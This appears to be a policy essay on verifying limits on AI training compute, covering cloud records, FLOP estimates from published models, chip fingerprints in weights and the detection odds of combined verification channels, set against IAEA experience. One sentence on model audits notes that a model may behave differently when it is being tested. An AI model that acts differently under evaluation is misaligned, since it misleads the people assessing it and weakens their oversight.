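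Chinese companies have also tried to own more of their overseas computing power. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. If it had approved them, the purchase would have roughly matched all the computing power that China rents abroad. The verifier could have examined the export licences but would have had no independent record of who used the chips.

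The largest gap is in clouds that the monitored state controls. If rented access provides a fifth of China's computing power, the November rule doesn't cover the other four-fifths. Chinese cloud providers also keep customer records, but a state that wanted to break a compute cap could order them to alter those records or omit a secret project. A Chinese verifier would have the same problem with American providers. Cloud records are most trustworthy when the provider and the customer are under different governments, or when the customer is a company hiding a run from its own government.

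### Pooling records between providers

Splitting work between providers is the easiest of these gaps to narrow. Heim and Egan suggest that providers use a cryptographic method called private set intersection to compare their lists of customers approaching the reporting threshold. This lets two providers find the names on both lists without showing each other the rest.

In one common version, each provider converts a customer's identity into a number h by a public formula. One provider raises h to a secret power a, the other raises it to a secret power b, and both keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number. They exchange the results, and each applies its own secret power to the other's list. The order makes no difference:

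(h^a)^b = (h^b)^a

A customer on both lists produces the same final number twice. The providers can't practically identify the customers whose numbers don't match.

The method finds only customers who are on the providers' lists, so what it misses depends on how much computing power a customer must use to be listed. Suppose a cap forbids runs above 10^25 FLOP and providers list anyone who has used at least half of that. A customer who used 4 × 10^24 FLOP at each of three providers would exceed the cap by 20% and appear on no list. Someone with n providers can use almost n times the listing level without being listed. To catch a run of 10^24 FLOP split among ten providers, each would have to list customers from 10^23 FLOP, which is about 100 H100s for a month, and the lists would then include many ordinary businesses.

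Each match also reduces the customer's privacy, because a provider learns that its customer uses a competitor. That information is commercially valuable, and Heim and Egan warn that such exchanges have to respect antitrust law. A match doesn't show the customer's total usage, so someone still has to add it up across providers.

Providers could instead report every large customer to one authority, which would add up each customer's use. This would catch more customers who split their use among providers, and no provider would learn anything about its competitors' customers. But the authority would know how much computing power each AI developer rents and where, and could often guess from this when a new model was coming. That may be acceptable for a cap within one country, but American and Chinese developers seem much less likely to both accept it under a treaty, unless the authority received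 only encrypted totals and learned a customer's name only when their sum passed the limit.

Either system would need to link records of the same customer under different names. Two subsidiaries with separate contracts would produce different numbers in the comparison, so providers would have to enter the ultimate parent company, which they may not know. Neither system would cover providers that stay out. Heim and Egan expect strict rules in one country to push some customers towards less regulated providers abroad, so they recommend that the United States coordinate its checks with other governments.

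## Can the computation used be read off the finished model?

A finished model allows only a rough estimate of the computation used to make it, which could often be several times too high or too low. That estimate may still be the best evidence a verifier has where cloud records are missing or unreliable. A verifier can calculate the computation from the model's size and training data, infer it from what the model can do, or look for traces that the chips left in the model's parameters.

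### Two estimates of one run

The usual estimates use the two formulas from the start, 6 × parameters × tokens and chips × peak speed × utilisation × time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, is a good test of both because its developer published the main figures each one needs.

The model has 671 billion parameters, but each token passes through only part of the network, so only about 37 billion parameters are active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

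6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

For the other estimate, DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, for about 54 days, or 4.7 million seconds. With a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 35%:

2,048 × 10^15 × 0.35 × (4.7 × 10^6) ≈ 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP

The match is partly luck, because a utilisation of 40% would have given 3.9 × 10^24. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high. An auditor who assumed 35% of that peak would have got 6.7 × 10^24. An auditor who multiplied by all 671 billion parameters instead of the active ones would have got a figure 18 times too high.

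In *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Unemployment Labs estimated from DeepSeek-V3's size and training data that the training run needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips, which fits the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. The calculation therefore works well when its inputs are right.

### What an outsider has to guess

An outside auditor usually lacks several of the inputs, and nearly all of them if the developer keeps the model's parameters (its weights) private.

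| Input | Published weights | Private weights |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Auditor can count them | Guess, for example from chip memory |
| Active parameters | Follow from the published design | Guess |
| Training tokens | Developer's figure, if there is one | Guess |
| Chips, time and utilisation | Developer's figures, if there are any | Guess from data centres or spending |

One way to guess the size of a private model is to assume that its developer built it to fit the memory of the machines that will run it. A commenter on *my picture of the present in ai*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this method for server racks with 14 or 20 terabytes of memory and estimates 6 to 7 trillion parameters, or 12 to 15 trillion if the developer makes full use of 4-bit numbers. The commenter guesses that Mythos, an Anthropic model, has 10 trillion.

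The share of parameters that are active is even harder to determine. The ratios in the comment range from about 1 in 8, for GPT-4, to about 1 in 30, for the Chinese model Kimi K2. A model with 10 trillion parameters could therefore have between 330 billion and 1.25 trillion active ones.

These errors multiply. Suppose the auditor also knows only that the developer used between 10 and 40 trillion tokens. The estimates then run from 2 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a 15-fold range. The auditor could conclude that the run broke a cap of 10^25 and stayed below one of 10^27, but couldn't tell whether it exceeded 10^26. The extremes rarely coincide, though. If two inputs are each uncertain by a factor of two and their errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 2.7, not 4.

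Published weights remove only some of the uncertainty. Unemployment Labs estimated how many chips were used to train each of five recent Chinese models with published weights, and its highest estimate for each model is 8 to 18 times its lowest. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports that the researchers are not confident in these numbers. Some of the range probably comes from not knowing how long the runs lasted, which affects the estimated number of chips but not the total computation.

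The first formula can also leave out a large part of the computation, because it covers only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute and that most estimates count only the final pretraining run. Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies* reports that pretraining made up 90–99% of the total when the EU drafted its AI Act, so the omission mattered less then. Developers now use much more compute after pretraining.

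Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 50 trillion tokens in its attempts at problems during reinforcement learning. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating them takes 10^25 FLOP, about as much as pretraining the same model on 17 trillion tokens. The model is no larger afterwards, and the attempts aren't counted as pretraining text.

### Inferring computation from capability

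An auditor who knows none of these inputs can still test the model and ask how much computation such a good model would normally need. This relies on scaling laws, which relate training compute to a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. A simple version is:

loss = a × C^(−b)

Here C is the training compute, and a and b depend on the training method and the test text. If b is 0.05, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%, so when an auditor estimates compute from the loss, a 3.4% error in the loss changes the estimate by a factor of two. If a developer finds a method that gives a 10% lower loss for the same compute, an auditor who still uses the old formula will overestimate the compute about eightfold.

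Outsiders often can't measure the loss of the pretrained model, because the developer releases only the version that has gone through further training. They have to use scores on practical tests, which vary less smoothly with computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into one scale of capability, so that researchers can compare models that have no test in common. The paper deliberately makes no assumption about how capability depends on training compute, so an auditor who wants to convert a score into FLOP has to add one.

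Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that a model's pretraining loss would be a poor guide to the computation used to train it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models and discusses those that OpenAI had released, which are on a different scale. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, gives these losses alongside scores on Anthropic's own capability index.

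| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, but reinforcement learning made o1 much more capable. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. An auditor who used capability to rank these models' pretraining would probably put GPT-4.5 and o3 in the wrong order.

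Judging by capability can also lead an auditor to overestimate the computation used to train a model. Better algorithms continually reduce the computation needed for a given capability; one older estimate had it halving about every nine months. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, also reduces the computation the developer needs, because much of the useful computation took place elsewhere. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from them through distillation, published ideas and similar means. An auditor who judged a Chinese model by its capability alone would therefore attribute some American computation to its developer.

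A model that broke the cap can just as easily look too weak to have done so, because the developer wasted computation on a poor method or the auditor tested the model too briefly. In *More compute, more capability*, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the limits on how much computation AI agents could use during a test, and the measured capability changed. A model that looks weak may only need more time on the test.

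OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Verifiers would then not need to infer the FLOP used. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers loss a good candidate for tracking progress. But Kaplan objects that a loss limit ignores reinforcement learning, and that developers could make their measured loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't pay for a low loss. To check a loss limit, a verifier would need access to the pretrained model and a test text that the developer couldn't prepare for.

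### Anthropic's correction

Developers rarely disclose enough to show whether outside estimates are accurate. In a partial exception on 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations in training. These included models that advanced the frontier, and some used far less. Public estimates had typically been too high. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability.

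In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted an earlier correction of this kind from a note by the writer Ethan Mollick. Anthropic had contacted Mollick after an article appeared and told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

If algorithms improve faster than outsiders realise, outsiders who infer training compute from a model's performance will usually guess too high. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored unexpectedly well, *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* offered a jump in training compute as one explanation, having found no reliable estimates for recent models. That explanation may be right for Mythos Preview, since Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models.

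The statement is weaker as evidence about any particular model. It gives only an upper limit, so an outsider who had guessed 3 × 10^26 for one of the models it covers now knows that the guess was at least three times too high, but not whether it was 30 times too high. It is also unclear which computations Anthropic counted. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. If Anthropic left out some of the computation used to generate data, the same model could be above 10^26 under a cap that included it.

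Anthropic also has an interest in the subject. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, used the disclosure to support lowering the regulatory threshold from the 10^26 used by California and New York to 10^25, which the company has favoured since June. McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure hurt Anthropic competitively and that the lower threshold might affect it more than most developers, which makes the statement more believable. He also thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, estimates for OpenAI's or Google's models may not be too high by the same factor.

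Under a compute cap, estimates that are too high produce false accusations, and an accused developer could clear itself only by disclosing what it normally keeps secret. A verifier that had learned from such errors to discount high estimates might dismiss a correct one.

### Traces of the chips in the weights

A model's weights may reveal what kind of chip a developer used. In November 2026, Will DePue of Unemployment Labs reported that six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group carry signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which nobody may export to China without a US licence.

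Before training starts, software fills the model with random-looking numbers calculated from a starting number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, but the chip divides the work among its processor cores, so the number of cores affects which random number ends up in which position. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using…* lists 132 cores for Nvidia's older Hopper chips, which include the H100, and 148 or 152 for the two Blackwell groups.

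Training changes the numbers but leaves a faint trace of their starting values. DePue's team recreated the starting values for many combinations of seed and chip layout, then checked which ones matched the published weights. Even a tiny resemblance is convincing across so many numbers. The strength of a match, measured in standard deviations (sigma), is roughly

strength = correlation × √(number of parameters compared)

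With a billion parameters, a correlation of 0.002 is 63 sigma above chance. The team tried about 6 trillion combinations, so the best accidental match should reach about 8 sigma. The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma.

The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the team reproduced two of the Blackwell matches on physical chips. The only alternative Unemployment Labs identified is specially configured AMD hardware, which it ruled out for one model and considers very unlikely for the other five. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *SeedPrints*, that a model's random starting values leave persistent traces that depend on the seed.

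This is strong evidence that Blackwell chips generated the starting values, but weaker evidence that they did the training. A developer could start a model on one machine and train it on another, though there is little obvious reason to. The weights also don't show where the chips were. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese companies can get Blackwell chips only by renting or smuggling them, and the signature doesn't show which they did.

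The signature also doesn't measure how much the chips computed, so Unemployment Labs had to return to the formula that uses parameters and tokens. It estimates that Kimi K3, one of the six models, needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. If each chip is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, 2,500 of them running for two and a half months at 35% utilisation would perform roughly 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well above the threshold in the strictest proposed ban and far below the threshold in the loosest, but the figure is only as reliable as the token count.

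For a verifier, the seed may be more useful than the chip type. Kimi K3.1-Pro starts from the same seed as Kimi K3, so it may be the earlier model with further training. If a developer declared it as a new run and reported only the additional work, an auditor who saw the shared seed would know to ask about the computation used to train the original. Another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7-Code, has mostly weights from the Hopper period and a small part that matches Blackwell. An auditor could use this difference to tell which parts the developer added later.

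The method needs access to the weights and depends on the software that generated their starting values. It worked on models whose developers had no reason to expect it. Now that it is public, it may work less well on models from developers who want to hide how much computation they used.

### What an audit adds

An auditor with the weights and the training records can replace most guesses with measurements. The auditor can count the parameters, see from the design how many are active, and compare the declared number of tokens with the stored training data. The developer's logs should show which chips ran and for how long.

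Erben and colleagues suggest checking a declared total by comparing the parameter-based and hardware-based estimates. Suppose the parameter-based estimate is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware-based estimate, calculated from the logs, is 6.6 × 10^24. The chips may have run less efficiently than the auditor assumed, or the developer may have declared only half of the computation.

The auditor should measure utilisation separately, for example by running a short stretch of the training on the same kind of hardware, rather than rely on the developer's figure. Developers normally calculate utilisation by dividing the result of the first formula by what the chips could have done at peak speed. If the auditor puts that figure into the second formula, the two estimates will always agree, whatever the developer left out.

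Research on proof of training looks for ways to establish that a developer's records describe the run that produced the model. One method, Shavit's transcript checks, repeats selected stretches of training. If the transcript lists a starting seed, an auditor could strengthen these checks by generating the initial weights from it and testing whether the final weights still resemble them. A model also tends to predict text it has just trained on slightly better than comparable new text, so an auditor with intermediate copies of the model can test whether the developer used the declared data at the declared time. Neither test shows how many attempts the developer generated and discarded, or how much computation went into a different model that supplied the training text.

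Even a perfect audit covers only the models that a developer presents, so it can miss a run of any size. Kaplan's charts include three Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026 that the company had not released, so outsiders who studied only released models could not have examined them. According to 机器之心, the November model scores 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

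Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting independent evaluators, who would have access similar to employees' and could test such internal models. This should help with companies that cooperate, but a state running a secret project would not invite evaluators into it. Tests of the models a developer does present can also mislead, because a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

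## How many independent signals does a verifier need?

A verifier would need only three to five channels if each one caught 50% to 70% of violations and their misses were unrelated. But a prover can look for a violation that most channels miss for the same reason, and a long list of channels may be no better at catching that violation than one or two.

### Multiplying the misses

Suppose that n independent channels each miss a certain violation with probability m. The chance that they all miss it is:

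joint miss probability = m^n

If each channel independently misses half of all violations, four channels together miss about 6% and five miss about 3%. The number of channels needed to reach a given detection rate rises quickly as each one misses more.

| Miss probability of each channel | Channels needed for a joint miss below 5% |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 70% | 9 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |

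Improving a channel can therefore be as useful as adding one. Cutting one channel's miss probability from 50% to 25% halves the probability that every channel misses, and so does adding a channel with a 50% miss probability.

Each extra channel also adds false alarms. If five independent channels each raise a false alarm about 5% of compliant provers, a verifier that acts on any alarm will wrongly suspect about 23% of compliant provers (1 − 0.95^5). It could wait for two alarms instead, but it would then miss every violation that only one channel detects. The table assumes that each channel misses half of all violations.

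| Rule | Violations missed | Compliant provers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five channels | 3% | 23% |
| At least two of five | 19% | 2% |
| At least two of eight | 4% | 6% |

A verifier can do better by treating the first alarm as a reason to investigate. Suppose an investigation confirms 90% of real violations and clears 90% of compliant provers. If any one of five alarms triggers it, the verifier misses about 13% of violations and wrongly accuses about 2% of compliant provers. The verifier then makes as few false accusations as under the two-alarm rule and misses fewer violations, but it has to investigate almost a quarter of compliant provers. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) compares this approach to pooled testing for a disease, in which a laboratory screens many people with a cheap test and then uses a more precise one on those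 who are flagged.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests starting an investigation with a request for clarification, then concentrating checks on the suspect site, and only in extreme cases demanding that the prover switch off some of its clusters.

False alarms can also have a common cause. A cryptocurrency mine has large cooling equipment and draws steady power, so it could look suspicious in both satellite images and electricity records. Alarms from both sources are therefore only slightly stronger evidence than an alarm from one.

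### When channels fail together

Five smoke alarms wired to the same fuse will all stay silent if the fuse blows. To include this kind of failure, let c be the probability that a violation falls into a blind spot shared by every channel. Outside that blind spot, the channels still miss independently with probability m:

joint miss probability = c + (1 − c) × m^n

Adding channels reduces only the last part, so the joint miss never falls below c. With m at 50%, the results are:

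| Channels | No shared blind spot | c = 5% | c = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 53% | 60% |
| 3 | 13% | 17% | 30% |
| 5 | 3% | 8% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 20.1% |

Testing the channels separately wouldn't reveal the problem. In the last column, each channel alone misses 60% of violations. A verifier that measured this and assumed independence would expect five channels together to miss 0.6^5, or about 8%, but they would miss 23%. To discover this, the verifier would have to test the channels together, for example by asking a team of experts to hide a mock violation from all of them.

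Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining independent methods to find hidden sites. When two methods miss the same site, one common reason is its small size. Satellite images and electricity records both become less reliable below about 10 MW, so a verifier that misses a small site in one source will probably miss it in the other.

Utility records and overhead imagery can also both miss a large site. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity. They conclude that a state might be able to generate substantial power covertly. If it put both the reactor and the chips underground, the site would be missing from utility records and hard to recognise from above.

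Records controlled by one state are also likely to fail together. A government could order its customs service, electricity companies and cloud providers to leave the same site out of their records. The three sets of records would then agree, and a verifier might mistake this for confirmation. A foreign seller's invoice or another country's export statistics would be a better check than a fourth domestic record.

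Channels can also share a starting assumption. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can get around both location checks and shipment tracking by renting data-centre capacity in another country. The chips stay where the records place them, so neither channel shows any movement. Chip inspections, location checks and material balances may also all rely on the same opening list of chips, in which case all three would miss any chips the prover left off it.

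Some measures that appear to be separate channels are parts of one. For example, the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would work alongside special verification hardware in other data centres. If each has a 90% chance of working and the scheme needs both, the scheme has an 81% chance of working. The formula m^n applies only when each part could catch the violation on its own.

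### Which channels can see which violation

A channel can reduce the chance that every channel misses a violation only if it can produce evidence of that violation. In the table below, "yes" means the channel can produce such evidence, even if it would often fail to, and "no" means it couldn't even with better equipment or more frequent checks of the same kind. "Checks of declared work" covers re-execution, network taps and accounting for chip-hours, while "people" covers whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The entries are judgements based on how each channel works, and nobody has measured most of them.

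| Violation | Chip records | Images and grid data | On-site sensors | Checks of declared work | Cloud records | Model audits | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large hidden site | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Extra work at a declared site | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Capacity rented in a country without inspections | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Many small hidden sites | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
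| Training passed off as inference | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Withheld model, trained at a declared site | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

The verifier has seven kinds of channel, but at most four can detect any one violation. A prover can reduce that number by never showing anyone the finished model, which rules out a model audit however the model was trained. If the prover also spreads the work over many small sites, the verifier is left with only chip records and people. The chip records depend on the opening list, and people may be too frightened or too loyal to speak.

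People are the only channel with a "yes" in every row, so whistleblowers and spies would be the best general backup. But their reliability is also the hardest to measure. A verifier can test a sensor on a thousand known training runs, but it has no comparable way to find out how often someone who knows about a secret project tells a foreign inspector.

Long lists of verification methods can therefore mislead. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms and sensibly groups them by target. Some would detect covert projects, while others would monitor declared organisations, check the use of declared chips or limit the spread of AI research. A verifier worried about a hidden site should count only the mechanisms for detecting covert projects.

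MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could keep a network of small sites secret under its proposed treaty, though it gives no probabilities. Its reasons are a thorough search for chips when the treaty begins, whistleblowers, and short-notice inspections. These three are only partly independent, since inspectors usually need a missing chip or a tip to know which building to visit.

Random inspections wouldn't need a tip, and they work well against scattered sites. MIRI expects such a network to need tens of thousands of sites. If 10,000 sites were spread among two million similar buildings, one building in 200 would contain a site, and 300 random inspections would have a 78% chance of finding at least one. Finding one small site might not expose the whole network, however. If the prover put all its chips in a single building, the same 300 inspections would have about a 0.015% chance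 of finding it.

### The prover chooses the violation

A prover that wants to avoid detection will choose whichever violation the verifier is least likely to notice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats a verification system as only as good as its weakest part:

chance of detection = the lowest chance of detection for any available violation

The example below uses invented numbers to show how much this matters. A verifier has five channels, and each cell in the table gives the chance that a channel detects a violation.

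| Violation | Chip records | Images and grid data | On-site sensors | Checks of declared work | Cloud records | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large hidden site | 50% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Extra work at a declared site | 0 | 0 | 50% | 70% | 0 | 85% |
| Rented capacity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Training passed off as inference | 0 | 0 | 10% | 60% | 0 | 64% |
| Many small hidden sites | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

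A prover that used many small sites would face only a 20% chance of detection, even though each channel detects at least half of the violations it is best at finding. Multiplying the channels' miss rates for those best cases would incorrectly put the chance at 99%.

Another sensor at the declared sites would not raise the 20% overall chance of detection, but better chip records would. If they could detect many small sites 70% of the time, rented capacity would become the prover's best option, and the overall chance of detection would rise to 60%. Improving the chip records further would not raise it again unless the verifier also improved its cloud records.

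The prover's best option for avoiding detection may be too expensive or too slow to use. MIRI's proposed memory limit, for instance, is meant to make a network of small sites cost more without making any one of them easier to see. The prover may also not know which violation is hardest to detect. If it chose among the five at random, its average chance of being caught would be about 62%, so a verifier benefits from keeping its weaknesses secret. But the verifier can't keep everything secret, because the prover will want to examine any equipment installed in its data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests publishing some methods so outsiders can test them and keeping others confidential.

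The formula is sometimes too optimistic, because a prover could combine violations, doing half of a forbidden run at a hidden site and half at a declared one, with each half too small to raise an alarm. The verifier could set the alarm threshold for each part at half of the overall limit. That would catch a run split evenly in two, but it would also increase false alarms, and a prover that used three or four methods at once could still stay below the threshold.

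Extra channels also carry a political risk. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, argues that verification problems in AI make one another worse. Limits on inspections protect a state's secrets but leave some uncertainty, which domestic opponents of an agreement can use to demand more checks. A state asked to accept five more channels might then withdraw access to one it already allowed. This is another reason to add channels only where they raise the lowest chance of detection.

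### What silence proves

When no channel raises an alarm, either the prover is complying or every channel has missed a violation. Bayes' rule shows how likely each explanation is. Let p be the probability of a violation before the verifier looks, and M the joint miss probability. Leaving false alarms aside:

probability of a violation after silence = p × M ÷ (p × M + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 20% and M is 5%. Out of 1,000 provers like this one, 200 would cheat, and the channels would miss 10 of them. The other 800 would comply. The verifier would detect no violation by 810 provers, 10 of whom were cheating, so detecting no violation lowers the probability that a prover is cheating from 20% to about 1.2%.

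Silence from a weaker set of channels proves much less.

| Joint miss probability | Violation likely before | Violation likely after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 1.2% |
| 23% (five channels with a 20% shared blind spot) | 20% | 5% |
| 80% (the illustrative case above) | 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 50% | 5% |
| 80% | 50% | 44% |

In the illustrative case, a year without alarms would barely change the estimate, because a prover using many small sites would usually trigger no alarms, just like one that complied. The estimate also depends on the starting probability, which the rule does not supply. Two governments with the same evidence but different views of the prover could therefore reasonably reach different conclusions.

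More years without a detection help only if each year gives the channels a new chance to detect a violation. If the channels together miss 5% of violations each year and the years are independent, a second year without a detection would reduce the probability of a violation from 1.2% to 0.06%. But a site that is too small for satellites to detect this year will probably be too small next year. If 20% of violations fall into a permanent blind spot shared by all the channels, the probability drops to about 5% after the first year and then stays just below that, however many years pass without a detection.

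Suppose five independent channels each miss half of all violations and have a 5% false alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, at least one alarm raises the probability of a violation from 20% to 52%, and at least two raise it to 90%. A verifier with only one alarm therefore has good reason to investigate but too little evidence to punish anyone.

### Do six layers give six chances?

Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, most of them at RAND, make the most ambitious claim of independence in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six "largely independent" layers of verification and argue that any one of them, if fully implemented, could verify compliance alone.

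| Layer | How it would work | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of what they computed | A flaw or sabotage in the chip |
| Network taps | Devices copy data that passes between chips | Encryption, or connections the taps don't cover |
| Sensors and re-execution | Meters and repeated calculations account for the chips' work | Measurement error, or forged records |
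| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | A small, loyal staff |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Employees who lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepts and hacking | Strict secrecy |

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared work took place as described, that it obeyed the rules, that known chips did nothing else, and that there are no large hidden clusters. Each layer on their list includes a way to do all four. They also put methods with similar assumptions into the same layer, so that a failed assumption would ideally disable only one layer.

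Baker and colleagues separated the layers as far as they could, but several still share some weaknesses. All three layers that rely on people become weaker if only a few trusted employees know about the violation. Large AI projects normally involve many more people, with published contributor lists naming 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. But they acknowledge that AI could automate much of this work, which would leave fewer people who could reveal a violation. Intelligence agencies would be the least affected, because they can also intercept messages and break into computers.

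The three technical layers all need secure hardware, which is hardest to achieve for security features inside AI chips. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's comparable security technologies in 2024. Taps and sensors can use simpler devices, but somebody still has to analyse their data on trustworthy computers. Baker and colleagues expect that provers could probably get around all three layers until there is much more research and testing.

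The layers overlap most in the search for hidden chips. The technical layers would rely on tracking every chip from the factory, or on chips and servers that refuse to do forbidden work. Neither helps with an ordinary chip hidden before the agreement began. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that locked chips provide only partial redundancy here, because the verifier first has to find the chip factories and perhaps older clusters by other means, such as human sources and satellites. This overlap matters most for a limit on capacity alone, where the other three tasks don't apply.

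If each of the six layers missed half of all violations and all were independent, together they would miss 1.6%. If the technical layers always failed together, and the personnel layers did too, the six would be equivalent to two independent layers and would miss 25%. The true figure is probably between these, but Baker and colleagues don't give the miss probabilities needed to calculate it.

Evading one layer can also make a violation easier for another to detect, so the probability that both miss it may be lower than if they were independent. A state would need engineers to sabotage a chip design, for example, and an interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about such a change. A data centre on the seabed would be hard to see from space, but the state might have to hire one of the few companies that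 know how to build one. Suppose two layers each miss half of all violations. If the effort to evade one reduces the other's miss probability to 30%, the probability that both miss a violation is 15% instead of 25%.

The scheme also covers only large violations, which Baker and colleagues define as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Three thousand H100s working for three months would perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The six layers might therefore be able to enforce a cap of 10^25 FLOP or higher, but they could miss a run of 10^24 FLOP. Nobody has built most of the technology, so the claim that each layer could be enough is based on a literature review, 18 expert interviews and the designers' own attempts to find weaknesses. The three layers closest to ready all depend on people, and they share the clearest weakness.

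### What Iraq changed in nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same difficulty for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material from civilian uses. According to Baker, it aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting the diversion of a "significant quantity" of the most sensitive material, which is roughly what a state would need for one weapon. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, though critics say a much smaller amount could be enough.

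The inspectors choose their methods to match the ways a state might cheat. They make quick, rough measurements of many containers to catch a state that takes a lot of material from a few, and precise measurements of a random sample to catch one that takes a little from many. They also combine different measurements, such as a container's weight and its contents, so that the state would have to falsify both.

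The 90–95% target applies to material at declared facilities, where inspectors concentrated most of their effort for many years. In 1991 they discovered that Iraq had an extensive secret nuclear programme, which the inspection system had largely missed. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that Iraq had exploited undeclared sites and foreign purchases. Inspectors then had similar problems checking whether North Korea's declaration was complete.

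Iraq's programme is an example of a prover choosing the violation inspectors were least likely to see. Baker reports no known case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, although seven states pursued nuclear weapons while they were members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspecting declared material more often would have done little to stop a state working elsewhere.

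The discovery led to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can add to their existing safeguards. It requires them to declare more sites and activities, including some that involve no nuclear material. It also lets inspectors visit a much wider range of places, often with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples at locations they find suspicious. The IAEA does not report that a state without the protocol has no secret facilities, because it has too little power to investigate them.

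Even with the protocol, inspectors depend heavily on others to tell them where to look. Baker concludes that tips from national intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable for finding undeclared facilities. An agency may have secret evidence that other governments don't trust, while inspectors can visit the site and produce evidence those governments do trust. The two together are more convincing than either alone, but inspectors will probably never visit a site the agency misses.

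When Baker wrote in 2023, the strengthened system had no known major failures. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the system works, because Iran was the only known case of a state pursuing weapons under the protocol. Inspectors did detect some undeclared activity there, but even a system that missed half of all violations would have about a 50% chance of catching a single attempt. The strengthened system may also have had failures that are still secret.

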